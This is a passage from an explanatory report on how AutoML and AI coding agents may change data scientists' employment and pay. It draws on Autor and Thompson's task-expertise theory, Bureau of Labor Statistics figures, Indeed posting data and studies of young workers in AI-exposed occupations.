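Software took over a lot of routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost the easy part of their job, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining problem-solving required more expertise, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking, so more people could do the job and pay fell.

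The argument assumes that each worker has to perform all the tasks left in the job, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. To test the argument, Autor and Thompson rated the expertise of tasks by the words in their official descriptions, counting rare, field-specific words as signs of expertise. They then compared changes in 303 occupations. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), a plainer account of the same work, reports that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall.

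Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting example: more productive clerks may have met all the demand for bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming that the elasticity, which the consultancy example leaves unspecified, is above 1.

Automation could raise or lower data scientists' pay. If tuning is the routine part of the job, automating it leaves harder work, such as spotting a column that doctors fill in after the diagnosis, and pay should rise. But if a lack of programming skill kept a customer service manager from building models, an agent that writes the code removes that barrier. More people could then do the job, and pay should fall, unless checking the agent's work requires just as much training.

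The same change can affect juniors and seniors differently. Autor and Thompson give the example of basic coding, which is a minor task for a senior software engineer but specialised expertise for a junior one. These are predictions from a general pattern, because the data end in 2018 and US statistical agencies did not recognise "data scientist" as an occupation before then.

### What official statistics show

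Employment and pay have both risen so far for American data scientists. The table's 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists*, and most of the 2025 figures from the Bureau's *Fastest growing occupations*, updated in August 2026. The 2025 pay range comes from *National Wages* on O*NET, an official database of occupations.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists' jobs | 245,900 | 275,600 |
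| Median annual pay | $112,590 | $120,230 |
| Pay at the 10th percentile | $63,650 | $67,240 |
| Pay at the 90th percentile | $194,410 | $199,130 |
| Median annual pay, all occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 |
| Projected growth in data scientists' jobs over ten years | 33.5% | 34.6% |

The number of jobs grew by 12% in a year. Median pay rose by 6.8%, compared with 3.0% for all occupations, not adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson argue that pay and employment move in opposite directions when the expertise a job requires changes, but move together when the amount of work rises. The figures therefore look more like growing demand than a change in who can do the job. But they cover one year, and some of the growth may come from employers giving existing work a new title.

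The official category for data scientists also includes business intelligence analysts, who mostly produce reports and charts, and clinical data managers, according to O*NET's *Data Scientists*. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* lists the same 245,900 jobs under business intelligence analysts because it has no separate count for them. Some of the new jobs may therefore belong to people who never train a model.

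Employment is hard to trace through AutoML's early years. Auto-WEKA appeared in 2012 and Google's commercial service in 2018, and there is no official count of data scientists from before the tools existed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warns that its totals for science and technology jobs are not directly comparable across years, because it adopted a new classification and changed its estimation method. The bureau's *STEM Occupations* reported median pay of $108,020 for data scientists and projected that their employment would grow 36% from 2023 to 2033. Pay has risen since then, and the growth forecast has hardly changed. The profession did not collapse once AutoML was widely available, but these figures don't show whether it would have grown faster without AutoML.

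#### How much weight the projections can bear

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) ranks data scientists third among the fastest-growing occupations, behind nurse practitioners and solar panel installers, and projects 371,000 data scientist jobs in 2035. It attributes the growth to businesses needing people to develop and apply AI. The projected growth works out to 3% a year, much slower than the 12% of the past year.

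The projection assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it has no data on how AI will change productivity from one industry to another, so it adjusts for new technology only where the evidence is convincing. It warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before. That could easily happen in data science, because agents have improved quickly on MLE-bench. Data scientists' third place in the projection is therefore weak evidence that automation will leave their jobs intact.

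The August release also introduced AI exposure categories, from low to very high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that statisticians ranked 831 occupations on five existing measures. Three estimate what AI could do in theory, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. A clustering program then sorted the occupations into four groups. Even a "very high" rating is not a forecast of job losses. The theoretical measures reflect AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, and all five measures treat tasks as independent, whereas Autor and Thompson's argument depends on tasks coming in bundles.

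Data scientists belong to the most exposed of 22 broad occupational groups, by one theoretical measure. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that language models could affect 74% of the tasks in an average computer or mathematical occupation, compared with 7% in construction.

### Why job postings fell while employment grew

Job advertisements show a much weaker market. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026), postings for data and analytics jobs on the website Indeed were 40.1% below their February 2020 level on 23 January 2026, and 10.1% lower than a year earlier. Postings for all jobs were 4.4% above their February 2020 level, so the weakness was specific to certain fields. On 18 September, postings for all jobs were still 3.5% above that level, according to FRED's *Job Postings on Indeed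 in the United States* (2026).

Job postings reflect hiring rather than total employment, so they can fall while employment grows. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, and in one year employers hire 22,000 and 10,000 leave. Employment grows by 12,000. The next year, employers hire 40% fewer, or 13,200, but only 8,000 people leave because other jobs are hard to find. Employment still grows by 5,200. Something like this may have happened in 2025, which Indeed Hiring Lab describes as a "low-hire, low-fire" year. A large fall in postings can therefore hurt graduates and people changing jobs long before it lowers total employment.

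The figures also cover different groups and dates. Indeed's "data and analytics" sector does not match the official occupation, and its index leaves out jobs that employers fill without advertising on Indeed. The index compares current postings with those of February 2020, while the official employment figures compare 2025 with 2024. Bain's *Global Job Market Trends* (2026) describes postings in general as an early sign of demand, but adds that employment may hold up better.

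The timing of the fall makes AutoML an unlikely main cause. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, postings that mentioned AI almost tripled from February 2020 to March 2022, and most of that growth was in traditional fields such as machine learning. AutoML was on sale throughout that period. Postings then fell quickly, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CIO Dive reports that Indeed's economist Laura Ullrich blames the weak market partly on companies hiring too many people after the pandemic and partly on AI.

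By December 2025, 45% of data and analytics postings mentioned AI. This doesn't necessarily show that employers want people who can work with language models, because Indeed Hiring Lab's list of AI terms includes "machine learning" and "data science", which were common in such postings long before ChatGPT. Postings for software developers, a neighbouring field, are better evidence of a possible recovery. They rose by 14% in the year to April 2026, though Indeed Hiring Lab reports that they were still about 30% below their pre-pandemic level.

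### Young workers in exposed occupations

If employers have cut hiring more than existing jobs, people at the start of their careers should be affected most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. From November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

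Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, and base pay did not adjust. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained through experience.

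They call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the divergence. Some of it began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. The findings also pool all exposed occupations and hold when computer jobs are excluded, so the 19% figure doesn't measure what happened to young data scientists.

The decline looks milder in a national household survey. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses data up to September 2026 and calculates the change in employment in the most exposed occupations in three ways. Employment was 0% to 4% higher than before among 22- to 25-year-olds and 5% to 9% higher among 30- to 49-year-olds. Young workers fell behind the older group, but their employment did not clearly drop. The standard error for the young group was between four and five points, larger than the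 change in all three versions.

#### The dispute over the cause

Frank and colleagues think interest rates are a better explanation than AI for the rise in unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI. They estimated this risk for each broad group of occupations from unemployment insurance claims. It began to rise in the exposed groups in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release but about when the US central bank began raising interest rates. When they added the interest rate to their statistical model, the period after ChatGPT's release no longer had a significant effect of its own.

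This is a serious objection to dating the effect from November 2022, but claims data are poorly suited to detecting the pattern in the payroll records. If employers respond to AI by not hiring graduates, few workers lose a job, so few people become eligible for benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. They found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this decline also began before ChatGPT. However, their records of new jobs end in December 2024. In the payroll data, the gap kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

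Other estimates lie in between. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites Tucker's finding of a 12.4% decline in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries, up to a quarter of which Tucker attributed to monetary policy. Comparisons between firms conflict. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports a study in which firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22%, starting in 2023, while Frank and colleagues cite analyses of job postings that found no reduction in hiring where adoption was highest. AI probably accounts for some of the recent decline in employment among young workers, but how much is unclear.

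None of these series isolates the effect of AutoML. Automated tuning, language models, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom all affected the same employers within a few years. "Exposure" in these studies also means exposure to AI in general, mostly language models. Comparing firms that bought an AutoML tool with firms that didn't would help only if the two groups were otherwise alike. But a firm may buy the tool because it is growing, or because it has failed to hire a data scientist, and either would affect its employment even without the tool.

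### Who is likely to gain

#### Firms and the people who use the tools

The simplest argument for wide gains is that automation helps firms that could not afford a specialist. At the median wage of $57.80 an hour, a model that takes 100 hours costs $5,780 in wages, so a small insurer that expects to earn $4,000 from it will not commission one. If software halves the hours, the wages fall to $2,890 and the insurer comes out $1,110 ahead, provided that the model is as good and other costs are small. A firm that was already paying for the model gains more than the insurer, because it saves $2,890.

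We can only guess how often this happens. The Kenyan health organisation with the chatbots may be one example, but most people interviewed about AutoML worked for organisations that already had technical staff.

Less experienced workers might gain too. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a large field study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity most among novices, perhaps because it passed on the methods of better workers. But novice modellers may not find out for months that a model is wrong, whereas novices in customer support soon learn whether the customer is satisfied. Firms can also respond to higher productivity by employing fewer juniors.

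#### Cloud providers

Cloud companies sell the computing time that a search uses, so they can profit from every extra configuration a customer tries. They also keep customers who have built their models on their platform. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in computing infrastructure and related services will grow by 25.1% by 2035 and attributes much of this to AI. The projection doesn't cover profits, and AutoML's share of the job growth is unknown. Free tools such as AutoGluon limit what a provider can charge for the search itself, though not for the computers it runs on.

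Customers who let agents build whole models also pay for the language model, so some of the money saved on labour goes to AI companies. Claude Code cost about $512 per Kaggle competition, which is nearly nine hours' pay at the median wage for a data scientist. A cheaper agent cost $41, less than one hour's pay.

#### People affected by the predictions

Cheaper predictions may eventually lower prices or improve services, but competition largely determines whether customers benefit. A phone company with few rivals can keep the savings. Loyal customers may even pay more if the company can better predict who will leave, because it no longer has to offer them a discount. None of the studies above measures these effects.

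People who make routine judgements for a living could also lose out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that employment will grow by a third for data scientists but fall by 6.2% for credit authorizers and checkers and by 5.1% for claims adjusters and examiners. AI-related productivity gains are part of the reason for the declines. The losses from automated prediction may therefore fall mainly on these workers rather than on data scientists.

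### Who may lose

#### New data scientists

Under its official description, the occupation requires a bachelor's degree but no experience or on-the-job training. Graduates hired on those terms would often have started by cleaning tables, writing queries and tuning models, which software now does well. The 2024 projection implied about 23,400 openings a year, with about 8,250 coming from growth and the rest from replacing people who leave. If employers use agents instead of replacing juniors who leave, openings could fall by more than half without anyone losing a job.

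There is evidence that young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind, but none that AutoML has hurt new data scientists. Training in the exposed skills still has value. Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more material related to what language models can do found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release. Among graduates who entered highly exposed occupations, those with more of this coursework also had higher pay in their first jobs. However, a machine-learning model estimated the pay figures, and the graduates who chose those courses may have differed in other ways.

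The longer-term worry is that automation could lead to a shortage of experienced data scientists. Junior staff learn to recognise a bad validation split partly by making one and having a senior colleague find it. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money now and can hope to hire experienced people from companies that still train them. If every company does this, there will be fewer to hire. This is plausible, but no data yet show such a shortage. Schools or simulated projects might also replace some of the practice, and agents may improve faster than the supply of experienced people shrinks.

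New kinds of work may appear, as data science did. Autor and Thompson reject the idea that the amount of expertise is fixed, but they point out that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose skills have lost value. For example, a graduate who can no longer find a job tuning models gains little from a shortage of people who can audit agents, unless someone trains the graduate to do that work.

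#### Organisations that lose the ability to judge their models

Suppose the phone company dismisses its only data scientist and gives the customer service manager an agent. It saves about $120,000 a year at the median wage, plus other employment costs. Two years later the billing department changes a code, and the model starts flagging the wrong customers. If the company sends 2,500 of them a $50 discount before anyone notices, it wastes $125,000. The saving appears in the accounts immediately, but the company may never record the loss as the cost of a bad model, because the manager sees only that the discounts didn't work.

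The evidence for this risk is indirect. Hospitals that bought the same sepsis model had to choose their own alert thresholds, so they still needed somebody who could test it. In the experiment on developers learning a new library, those who used an AI assistant understood the library less well afterwards. Neither case shows an organisation losing a skill it once had, and it is unknown how often this happens after a company adopts AutoML.

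Outside auditors or the software's supplier could do some of the checking, and one auditor can serve many small companies. They would still need someone at the company to explain when each column of data becomes available and what has changed since last year. A company that has never had a data scientist has no expertise to lose, and a cheap model may be an improvement on guesswork. The danger is greater for a company that relies on its models for decisions such as lending or medical care and dismisses the people who knew how they were built.
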